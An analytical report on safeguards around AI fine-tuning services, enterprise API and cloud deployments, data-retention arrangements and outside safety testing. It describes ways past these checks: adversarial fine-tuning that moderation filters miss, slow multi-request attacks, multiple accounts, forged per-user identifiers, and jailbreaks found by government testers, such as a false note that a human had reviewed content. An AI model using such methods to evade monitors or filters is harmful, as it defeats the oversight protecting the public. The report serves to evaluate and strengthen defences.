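At the time, Google was the only one of the three companies that let customers fine-tune the model the institute treated as the company's flagship. OpenAI and Anthropic offered older or smaller models for fine-tuning, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google may have changed which models it offers since then.

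The institute's index records safety mitigations for fine-tuning at Anthropic and Google but mentions none at OpenAI, even though OpenAI had been testing customers' finished models since at least June 2025. The index cites documents from Amazon and Google as evidence that these mitigations are "in place", but it doesn't report a test of whether they work.

Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their flagship models, so anyone with suitable hardware could retrain them without permission or a fine-tuning service. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards (ones designed to survive retraining) on any of these models.

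### The developers' checks

A developer can step in before training, after training, or once the customer starts using the model.

Before training, a filter checks the customer's file for harmful examples. Microsoft stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. It tells the customer which kinds of content it found, such as hate or violence, and doesn't charge for the failed job. Anthropic also filters training data.

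The developer tests the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft tests for harmful responses, and Anthropic runs an automated evaluation to check that the model's harmlessness hasn't degraded. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed.

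None of the 13 categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, although the one on illicit advice could cover both. OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds in this section, so outsiders can't tell how much worse than the original a fine-tuned model can be before OpenAI blocks it.

Once the model is in use, developers can enforce their usage policies on the customer's account, as they do with other customers. None of these companies appears to have published error rates for its fine-tuning checks, such as the share of harmful models that pass or the share of harmless models that fail.

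Anthropic switches its checks off in a few negotiated cases. According to its February 2026 risk report, it does this only for "especially low risk use cases that involve company personnel". It is unclear whether "company personnel" means Anthropic's staff or the customer's. Anthropic doesn't say how many exceptions there are or what replaces the checks.

Anthropic argues that the less capable models these checks cover, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker has full access to them. In its trial of bioweapon planning, participants who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the control group's score, well below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections. The margin was narrower on one virology task, where Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and the threshold was 0.8.

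If Anthropic is right about these models, catastrophic risk stays low even when the fine-tuning checks fail, and a few exceptions make little difference. The argument doesn't apply to lesser harms, such as fraud, or to a company that lets customers fine-tune its flagship model.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of the kind of fine-tuning honest customers do. Canada's National Research Council did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, using 14,624 examples from each of two popular collections of general questions and answers. They left out all safety-related questions.

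They then sent every model 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark covering topics such as hate speech, crime, and unqualified medical or legal advice. Another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for both models on both collections. To find the cause, the researchers had Meta's model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. The score rose much less, and it fell after one round of training on one of the collections. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

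The scores also varied when the researchers repeated each job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of the training. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a score of 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Even a single fine-tuned model could answer the same request differently on different days. When asked to insult a group of foreign students, one model scolded the user on the first attempt and wrote racist remarks on another.

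This instability is a problem for any check with a pass threshold. If the threshold fell between those two scores, two customers could upload the same file and only one would get a working model. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the training and the tests, though they acknowledge the cost. OpenAI could reduce the problem by testing each model several times and averaging the results, but that wouldn't show how the same training job would have turned out with another seed.

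The results were better on OpenAI's own service, where Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same collections and the new models were on average safer than the original. According to the service's log, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating a finished model before making it available. The researchers take this as a sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, but they couldn't tell whether the improvement came during training or from moderation afterwards.

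The fine-tuned models refused more requests than the original, but some of their answers were more abusive than any the researchers saw from it, including a threat to kill someone for voting. A test that only counts refusals would not detect the abuse.

The study also happened to show that OpenAI was monitoring how the researchers' account used its models. Partway through, OpenAI emailed them to warn that it had flagged the account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on promoting political beliefs. The same benchmark includes requests for help with terrorism and financial crime, but the researchers mention no warning about those, perhaps because the models refused them.

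OpenAI's safeguards may have worked well for honest customers in 2025, at least on one small model and two ordinary datasets. The results may not hold for attackers, who would choose their data far more carefully.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that attackers could defeat the defences on fine-tuning services. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, also defeated the defences of commercial services.

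Filters that read one training example at a time have a particular weakness, because a harmful dataset can consist entirely of examples that look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's public moderation filter on the data for eight attacks from earlier research. It flagged nothing in most of them. It did flag 10.75% of the examples in an ordinary dataset that the researchers had used as raw material. (The filter inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service may differ from the public one.)

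They proposed having an AI agent investigate each fine-tuned model before release. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, gets the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can read training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and compare their answers, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. If it finds something suspicious in the data, it can adapt the benchmark to test for it. After about 20 steps, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

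The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious models and five honest ones, all made through OpenAI's service. They audited each model 20 times with every combination of tools, so each combination had 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of honest ones. The detection rate is the share of audits of malicious models that scored above a chosen cut-off, and a false alarm is an audit of an honest model that scored above it.

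| What the agent could do | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read examples, question models, run an adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Combine ten audits that read examples and question models | 49.4% | 50.7% |

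The standard benchmark is probably the closest of these to the developers' own tests of finished models, and it detected fewer than one in five malicious models at a 1% false alarm rate. Developers may use better questions, but a fixed set can miss a model that behaves badly only in circumstances its maker knows about. An agent that has read the training data can look for those circumstances.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on allowing a 1% false alarm rate, which is one false alarm in 100 honest audits. Allowing none would have cut detection with every tool to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with an underlying false alarm rate of about 5%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five models, so the result is weak evidence of how many of the next thousand honest customers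 would be wrongly flagged. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same audits.

Some false alarms were partly justified. One model, trained on Kashmiri text with no bad intent, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The agent was right that the model had become less safe. A developer would want to know when safeguards have been weakened, whether by accident or deliberately, but it should probably warn the honest customer and close the attacker's account.

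The basic audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning job itself cost an average of $120. Combining ten audits would cost at least $10, still under a tenth of the price of most jobs if $120 is typical. Cost is therefore a weak reason not to run audits like these, although using every tool would cost more.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 partly because classifier guards made the stronger Claude Opus 4 refuse to engage with some of the dangerous material. An outside auditor wanting to use the best model would need an exemption from the guards, which is a form of privileged access.

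Egler and colleagues say the agent isn't ready for use, since attackers could still often evade it. They failed to distract it with misleading training data but think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the agent. Two of the three authors had ties to Anthropic, so the company at least knows about the agent.

### When attackers are rare

Even with a much better detector, most flagged jobs would come from honest customers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 honest jobs and 10 malicious ones, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged jobs would be malicious.

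| Detector | Attackers caught, out of 10 | Honest customers flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 |
| Agent with every tool | 5 or 6 | 100 |
| Ten combined audits, with no false alarms in testing | About 5 | 0, if that result holds |

The zero in the last row is uncertain. A detector that raised no false alarms in 100 independent tests could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and at that rate it would wrongly flag 300 customers.

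Detection can still help despite these figures, but they affect what a developer should do with a flag. Blocking every flagged job in the invented example would deny 100 honest customers their models. Reviewing the 109 flagged jobs by hand would be manageable, since staff could ignore the other 9,901. A second automated check with the same error rates would leave about 8 attackers and 1 honest customer flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. In practice many wouldn't be, since a job like the Kashmiri model would probably set off both checks for the same reason.

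An attacker can also submit a malicious job from each of several accounts. At a detection rate of 56%, someone using five accounts would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one job through, again assuming independent errors. Verifying customers' identities and linking accounts that belong to one person would therefore make the detector considerably more useful.

The 10 attackers in this example are invented because developers haven't published how many malicious jobs they find. Outsiders would need that number, as well as error rates, to estimate how many harmful models get through.

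### Since the 2025 studies

The biggest change is OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service. The notice in its documentation gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI was responding to the security findings. Customers will lose one way to retrain OpenAI's models, although those who use Microsoft's service may be able to continue for longer. It is unclear whether any of the companies changed its checks because of the outside research.

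Researchers have continued to find problems and propose new checks. *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) documents more safety failures after harmless fine-tuning. *DataShield* includes a filter that finds harmless examples likely to weaken refusals, which would help honest customers clean their data before training. *CANARY* (2026) examines a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and argues that harmful fine-tuning leaves a trace there before it shows up in what the model writes. The method needs no examples of known attacks, but outsiders could find it hard to use because it requires access to the model's inner workings.

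*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) is the closest to a 2026 retest. In its tests, OpenAI's public moderation filter flagged none of the attack datasets, and an AI auditor caught most of the older attacks but missed the new one. These findings are consistent with the 2025 results, but the paper tested the filter and the auditor separately, not a company's full set of checks.

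How much these checks matter depends on which models customers can retrain. An attacker who wants a model without refusals can download an open-weight one and retrain it without facing a filter, a test or the loss of an account. Defeating a service's checks gains the attacker little if the service offers only a model weaker than the best open ones. Claude 3 Haiku is probably weaker than those by now, and GPT-4.1 may be too. Retraining a flagship model, however, could give an attacker abilities that no open model has yet. Google's error rates would therefore have been the most useful to publish in late 2025, when customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro.

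## Enterprise API and cloud deployments

Most business customers connect their own software to the standard model, without retraining it, through an API run by the developer or a cloud provider. They usually get the same model and classifier guards as the public. But a business writes its own standing instructions, may refuse to let the developer store its conversations, and often gives access to thousands of people the developer knows nothing about. A published safety score applies to the business's deployment only if none of these differences changes the result.

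### xAI's separate results for API and web

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, once published results that let a buyer check this. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has one column for the API, which it describes as focused on enterprise use, and another for the consumer apps, which it calls Grok 4 Web. To test refusals, xAI sent thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model judge whether Grok had answered. All figures in the table are proportions, and a dash means there is no result.

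| Test | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | — |
| Malicious agent tasks answered | 0.14 | — |
| Agents hijacked by planted instructions | 0.02 | — |
| Virology questions correct, safeguards removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Lab protocol questions correct, safeguards removed | 0.47 | 0.44 |

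A *system prompt* is standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. API customers can write their own, but users of the consumer apps can't, so an attack through the system prompt is possible only on the API. xAI tested such attacks and found that the model answered about 1% of the harmful requests. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, a score of 0.01 on a test of 3,000 requests would mean between 15 and 45 answers, and a score of 0.00 could mean as many as 14.

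Grok 4 did much worse on malicious agent tasks than in chat, where its refusal scores were near-perfect. It complied with about one in seven of the agent tasks without a jailbreak. This matters to companies building agents on the API, and they couldn't have guessed it from the chat scores. xAI gives no result for the version of the benchmark that includes jailbreaks.

The two products also scored 11 points apart on virology, even though xAI removed the safeguards from both for this test. The company doesn't explain the difference, and some of it could be chance, but it suggests that even a capability score for one product may not apply to another that uses the same model.

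xAI did not repeat the split a month later. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has two columns again, but they compare the model with and without step-by-step reasoning. That comparison is useful too, since planted instructions hijacked the model in 3% of attempts without reasoning and almost never with it. xAI also explains that every conversation starts with a fixed safety prompt and that the customer's own instructions come after it. Readers therefore learn more about how the API works than they did from the earlier card, but can no longer compare its results with those of the consumer apps.

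### What OpenAI's scores cover

OpenAI's cards have no such columns. OpenAI ran the main content tests in its GPT-5.6 card on the model alone, without the monitors and other safeguards used in deployment. The scores are therefore relevant to business customers, who get the same model as everyone else. But they don't show how well the complete product works, or whether the API version works as well as ChatGPT.

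One set of figures in the card describes everyday use, but only of ChatGPT. OpenAI took past conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and counted how many new answers broke its rules. It forecast, for example, that about 9 in 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI doesn't use API customers' data for that purpose unless they opt in, so it had a good reason to leave them out. The forecast could still be very inaccurate for a debt collector whose system prompt tells the model to be firm with people who owe money.

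API customers can also write their own policy for which actions GPT-5.6 must ask the user to confirm when it operates a computer. OpenAI tested the model's confirmations with its own policy, so a business that writes a looser one to reduce confirmation requests would need to run its own tests.

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and, according to its release page, updated it the next day with information about safeguards in the API. Compared with the original, the updated card has three new paragraphs in the section on enforcement. In the first, OpenAI explains that a business serving many people can attach an identifier to each person's requests. In the second, it describes working with customers that do a lot of cybersecurity or coding work. For some of them, it keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, and with others it shares information about threats.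 In the third, it says that most customers, who do little cybersecurity work, will keep the existing arrangements.

The three paragraphs contain no test results. They also don't say how many customers let OpenAI keep flagged content, or how much cyber work a customer must do before OpenAI asks to keep it. The equivalent sections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are shorter. They keep the passage on identifiers but omit the one on cyber customers. All three cards say that enforcement thresholds and practices vary by product, without giving the thresholds.

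The Astra card gives more detail about a different safeguard, a monitor meant to detect when the model acts against its user's wishes. OpenAI says the monitor's coverage depends on how the customer's software connects.

| How the customer connects | Does the monitor run? | Can it pause the model? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with a lasting connection or saved reasoning | Yes | Yes |
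| Responses API, with neither | Yes, but it can't link requests together | No, though it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions API from this monitoring because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, which limits what it can do on its own. That reason is sensible, but OpenAI says in the card's opening summary that the monitoring covers "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment. If customers can still use tools through Chat Completions with reasoning off, the summary overstates the coverage.

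Businesses need this kind of information because two customers using the same model could get different protection if their programmers chose different interfaces. OpenAI doesn't publish the monitor's detection rate for any of the four rows. It warns that the monitor can miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

### Zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. Customers with zero data retention have OpenAI's approval to opt out of this. Real-time safeguards can still run, because the text has to pass through OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI has no stored conversation to review afterwards. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI has to report by law. Under the definitions used here, these customers are in a privileged tier, even though they use the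 standard model and real-time safeguards.

The main loss is the ability to connect requests. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If an attacker uses one account to send 40 questions about the same toxin over a month, each scoring about 0.3, all of them go through. Anyone reviewing the full month would notice the pattern, but a filter that scores each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones can't detect it.

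Zero data retention also prevents developers from reviewing past conversations. When Anthropic discovered that its contractors had been working without biology filters, it could search 133 million exchanges because the transcripts still existed. It could not have done this if the same fault had affected customers with zero data retention. Similarly, when someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can block it from then on but can't find out which of these customers have already used it. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in May 2025, when it described its monitoring of stored conversations as "subject to retention and privacy constraints".

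OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) says that the company's existing safeguards for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks show up only across several. It announces an extension called Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI's automated systems examine related conversations together while the customer keeps them on infrastructure it controls. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for instance to appeal against a block.

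Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. Anthropic has since relaxed that rule for eligible customers. Although it considered stored logs necessary in June, it now does without them for those customers until its own customer-hosted scheme is ready.

OpenAI's current documentation shows that there are now several arrangements between full logging and none.

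| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores for abuse monitoring | Who or what can review it later |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and staff |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or answers | Nobody |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | None; the customer stores them | Automated systems |
| Private retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it |
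| Safety retention | Content that classifiers flag | Automated systems and staff |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers by giving written notice. It can then move a customer to private retention, or to safety retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Safety retention resembles the arrangement for cyber customers that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.5 card in April.

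Private retention doesn't necessarily cover everything either. OpenAI says in its notes on one of its newer interfaces that it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests". The size of that sample matters a lot for spotting slow attacks. If it were 10%, a number invented for illustration, OpenAI would keep about 4 of the attacker's 40 questions, and 4 mildly suspicious questions look much more like ordinary curiosity than 40 do.

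The August post gives no test results for Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was still trying out with early customers. The documentation gives none either, but it refers readers to a technical white paper that may. OpenAI could measure how well the system detects misuse by replaying campaigns it has already caught on ordinary accounts, once with full logs and once with Private Safety Processing. If OpenAI found 20 campaigns using full logs and Private Safety Processing flagged 17 of them, customers and outsiders would know roughly how much misuse goes undetected because of the extra privacy.

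A second test should cover dishonest customers. The design works well when the customer is a bank and the attacker is one of its employees, since the bank's security team gets a detailed alert and knows which questions are part of the employee's job. It works less well if the company itself is a front, because the attacker then controls the storage and receives the alerts, while OpenAI has only a category and a severity level to act on. OpenAI sets technical requirements for the storage, but the August post doesn't explain what happens if a customer deletes or alters its records before the automated systems read them.

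Zero retention can still be reasonable despite these weaknesses. A hospital may be legally barred from sending patients' records to a company that keeps them, and stored confidential prompts are a target for thieves. Businesses that can't get these terms from one developer may move to another with weaker safeguards, or run an open-weight model with none. But a detection rate that depends on stored logs doesn't apply to customers with zero retention.

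### One account, many users

An API account often belongs to a business whose customers use the model. Suppose a tutoring company has 200,000 students who each send 10 questions a day. OpenAI sees 2 million daily requests from a single account. If its classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the account produces about 2,000 false alarms a day. A student who sends 30 dangerous requests adds only 1.5% to that number, and OpenAI can't tell that all 30 came from one person.

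OpenAI addresses this with the *safety identifier*, a code that the business attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. The business can make the code by scrambling an email address or user number, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. In the example, an ordinary student would trigger a false alarm about once every 100 days, so identifiers would make the student with 30 alarms in a day easy to spot.

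OpenAI describes the identifiers as "recommended but not required", but its enforcement gives businesses a strong reason to use them. In a clear case, OpenAI can block a single identifier without affecting other users. Without identifiers, it has to act against the whole organisation, even if only one user is responsible. If an account repeatedly crosses a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

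The business creates the identifiers, so their reliability depends on its honesty and competence. They don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a business that uses one for text and another for images has to send the same identifier to both. A blocked user who opens a new account with the business may get a new identifier. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this but can't easily check that they do. A malicious business could invent a new identifier for every request, making one attacker look like thousands of harmless users. OpenAI would then have to rely on patterns across the business's whole account.

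It is unclear how well the system works in practice. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the enforcement sections of its three cards give the share of API traffic that carries identifiers, the number of people OpenAI has blocked, or the number who came back under a new identifier. The share of traffic would be the easiest to publish. If 90% of traffic from consumer apps carries identifiers, OpenAI can single out most abusive users, but if only 20% does, it can't tell many of them apart from an app's other users.

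Zero retention makes the problem harder, because an identifier can link a user's requests only if some record of them is kept, such as a count of flags. OpenAI says its safety systems already return limited signals about flagged activity, so it may be able to count flags without keeping the text. Counting flags would catch the student who sends 30 openly dangerous requests, but would miss the attacker whose questions are each just short of being flagged.

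### The same model on other companies' clouds

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business may prefer to buy through the cloud that already holds its data, but this raises the question of whether Anthropic's safeguards run there too. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its classifier guards and access controls were consistent across all environments. It said its offline monitoring and jailbreak fixes also covered every environment, but "with some technical implementation differences".

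Anthropic's policy at the time required it to document how its models would meet the same standard in a partner's environment. The company kept that documentation internal "for confidentiality reasons", so outsiders don't know what the differences were. They could be trivial, such as a different log format, or important, for example if a repaired classifier reached one cloud a week after another or a cloud provider's privacy terms stopped Anthropic from reviewing conversations there.

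The batch tests in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly check this by sending identical prompts to Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms. They are a good way to find a platform where someone has left the safeguards off or is running an old version.

The bug bounty tests the classifiers, not how any particular cloud runs them. If the batch tests gave matching results across platforms, that would show that the same classifiers are working elsewhere, so an attacker on Amazon's cloud should find them about as hard to beat as the bounty hunters did. But Anthropic published no results from the batch tests, and it did not say how many prompts it sends or how often results have differed between platforms.

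Even identical results on two platforms would not reveal a shared weakness to a new jailbreak. The tests also cover only the settings on Anthropic's test accounts, which may differ from a real customer's. They leave out some versions of Claude on partners' infrastructure, such as Claude Gov, which runs on Amazon's classified networks and is not required to have filters.

Faults that affect only some servers are harder to find. If 2% of a cloud's servers were running without safeguards and 100 test prompts went to servers at random, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one prompt reached a faulty server. If the faulty servers were all in one region and the test prompts all went to another, the chance would be zero, however often Anthropic repeated the test. Anthropic could fix this by sending test prompts from customer-style accounts in each region.

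The batch tests also can't check anything that happens after the model answers, such as whether anyone reviews the flagged conversations, how long it takes to close an abusive account, or whether Anthropic or the cloud provider is responsible for closing it. Those are the areas where Anthropic mentioned differences between environments in its 2025 account.

### Filters that customers can change

Google and Microsoft also let businesses adjust some filters. As of late 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on its cloud described filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with a choice of severity levels. Customers could make them stricter or somewhat looser on their own, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Microsoft had a separate approval process for customers who didn't want its staff to review stored prompts, so a business with both approvals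 could use the models without those filters or human review.

Google gave developers more freedom. Its Gemini API documentation described adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For the Gemini 2.5 models, these were off unless the developer turned them on. Developers couldn't change some built-in protections, including those for child safety.

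There are good reasons to allow this. A service that moderates violent posts has to let the model read them, and a writing tool for novelists has to allow murder scenes. These filters also mainly cover ordinary harmful content, so turning them off doesn't necessarily remove protections against biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Buyers can have difficulty working out which settings a published safety score refers to. A score measured with Google's adjustable filters on would overstate the safety of the product that most developers got by default. If Microsoft's filters were on during a test, the result would be weak evidence of how safe the product is for a customer with permission to turn them off. Either company could run one fixed set of harmful and harmless requests at each setting and publish the results side by side, much as xAI did for its two products. A business could then see how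 much protection it would lose by loosening a filter, and how many legitimate requests it would stop blocking.

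## What outside evaluators were allowed to test

Anthropic and OpenAI have given several outside organisations far more access than customers get, including to models with no safeguards and, since August 2026, to some of the companies' internal data. The evaluators have mostly used this access to attack the default tier's safeguards, measure what models can do, or look for models acting against their developers' wishes. None of the published scopes for this work mentions customer vetting, exempt accounts or fine-tuning services.

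### Government testers

The oldest of these arrangements involve two government bodies, UK AISI and US AISI, the latter now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering four subjects, including how well the safeguards worked. They published their own technical report, which included a prompt they used for automated grading.

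By 2025 the institutes had much more access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added protections. Anthropic also gave them early versions of the classifier guards, documents on how the guards work, a record of known vulnerabilities and details of the specific requests it prohibits.

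The testers could also read the classifiers' scores, so they could tell that rewording a prompt had helped when its score dropped. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a guard blocked the prompt.

With this help they found serious weaknesses. They got past an early version of the guards just by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, encoded the harmful exchange so that the guards did not detect it, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just patching them.

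OpenAI gave AISI similar access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The tests began in May 2025, and AISI had helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans and selected safeguards so that AISI could test one part of the system at a time.

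AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Anthropic's contractor gap was a fault of this general kind, and it was open during part of the institutes' work on Anthropic's classifiers. An end-to-end test of the contractors' platforms in that period would probably have exposed it. But Anthropic describes the institutes' work as testing the classifiers themselves, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and doesn't mention any test of whether the classifiers were running everywhere.

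CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why it's worth trying an attack instead of only studying the design. Its experts found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Nobody has published a similar attempt to get past the vetting of exempt customers.

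AISI ended its 2025 work with a fairly favourable view of OpenAI's safeguards. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban a real attacker. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone with a stolen GPT-Rosalind account, who has no real-time filter to defeat and so wouldn't set off flags by testing jailbreaks. Their questions might still raise an alert, but AISI's result doesn't show how likely that is.

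Both 2025 accounts come from the companies, which describe the attacks but give few figures and don't say how long the jailbreaks took to find. OpenAI reports AISI's overall view in a short paragraph, though it later published more about AISI's cyber tests, including the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours. Neither account mentions exempt customers. OpenAI built custom configurations for AISI's tests, so it could presumably have built one that copied an approved customer's account.

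### What a model without safeguards can show

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026. OpenAI disabled the filters that block hazardous biology questions for the tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but that SecureBio chose its own methods.

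The evaluation mainly measured what the model could do. On a test of specialist knowledge that only a few scientists have, it scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. It also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions reached 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

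SecureBio used two versions of the model, one with its trained refusals and one without them, called "railfree". After the limited release, it ran a separate test of the safeguards with its BioTIER benchmark. The last column below compares each setup with a customer's.

| Setup | A result | Closest customer access |
|---|---|---|
| No filters or refusals | Usually found a known, though inconvenient, way past one DNA screening system | None of the tiers described so far |
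| No filters, trained refusals kept | Refused the DNA screening task outright | An exemption from classifier guards |
| After limited release | Refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones | Unclear |

(DNA manufacturers use screening systems to catch orders for dangerous sequences.)

The second row is the most relevant to exempt customers. It suggests that the model can refuse a plain request for dangerous help even when the filters are off. But SecureBio doesn't report trying to get around that refusal, and OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse fewer biology questions than its general models do.

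The 66% result measures safeguards, and it is not very good, since the best models on BioTIER refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. But it is hard to assign to a customer tier. Only trusted organisations had the model at the time of the limited release, and SecureBio doesn't say in its summary whether it tested their settings or the ones OpenAI planned for the public.

Even a perfect measurement of an unprotected model would leave most of the risk from a privileged tier unknown. For an attacker who wants to misuse such a tier, the chance of serious harm is roughly the product of four probabilities:

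1. The attacker gets an account.
2. The model's remaining refusals fail.
3. Monitoring doesn't stop the attacker in time.
4. The model's help is enough to make the attack succeed.

The second, third and fourth probabilities each assume that the earlier steps have happened. A capability evaluation is evidence about the fourth. Suppose the fourth is 10%. If the other three are each 1%, the chance of serious harm is one in ten million, but if they are each 50%, it is about one in 80. These numbers are invented, but they show how two tiers with the same model and the same capability scores could differ enormously in risk.

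OpenAI has tended to frame outside testing in terms of capabilities. It says it asks independent testers for a claim or assessment about "a particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, the subjects included working autonomously for long periods, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. These are sensible things to test before a launch, but the tests don't measure how easily the wrong person could get a less restricted version afterwards.

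### Which parts of Anthropic's risk reports had a review

In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material, and found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

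The February section on chemical and biological weapons, which contains the number of exempt users and the argument that misuse of exemptions is unlikely, doesn't appear to have had a similar review. METR's listed publications up to early November 2026 cover the two risk reports as follows.

| Section | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Not listed, though METR reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Reviewed, 20 October |
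| Automated research | Reviewed, 8 May | Reviewed, 5 November |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not listed | Not listed |

Another organisation could have reviewed the missing section, perhaps privately. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, had not asked for a review of the August report by the time it came out, and thezvi thinks it should ask for one at least next time. The Claude model that checked part of the August draft had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web, but that review was also about misalignment.

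The lack of review looks worse in hindsight, because the contractor gap later led Anthropic to raise its estimate of February's risk from these weapons. A reviewer who checked only the evidence in the report might well have missed the gap, since the report didn't mention the contractors. Asking Anthropic for every route to its models, and for proof that the guards were running on each one, would have given the reviewer a better chance of finding it.

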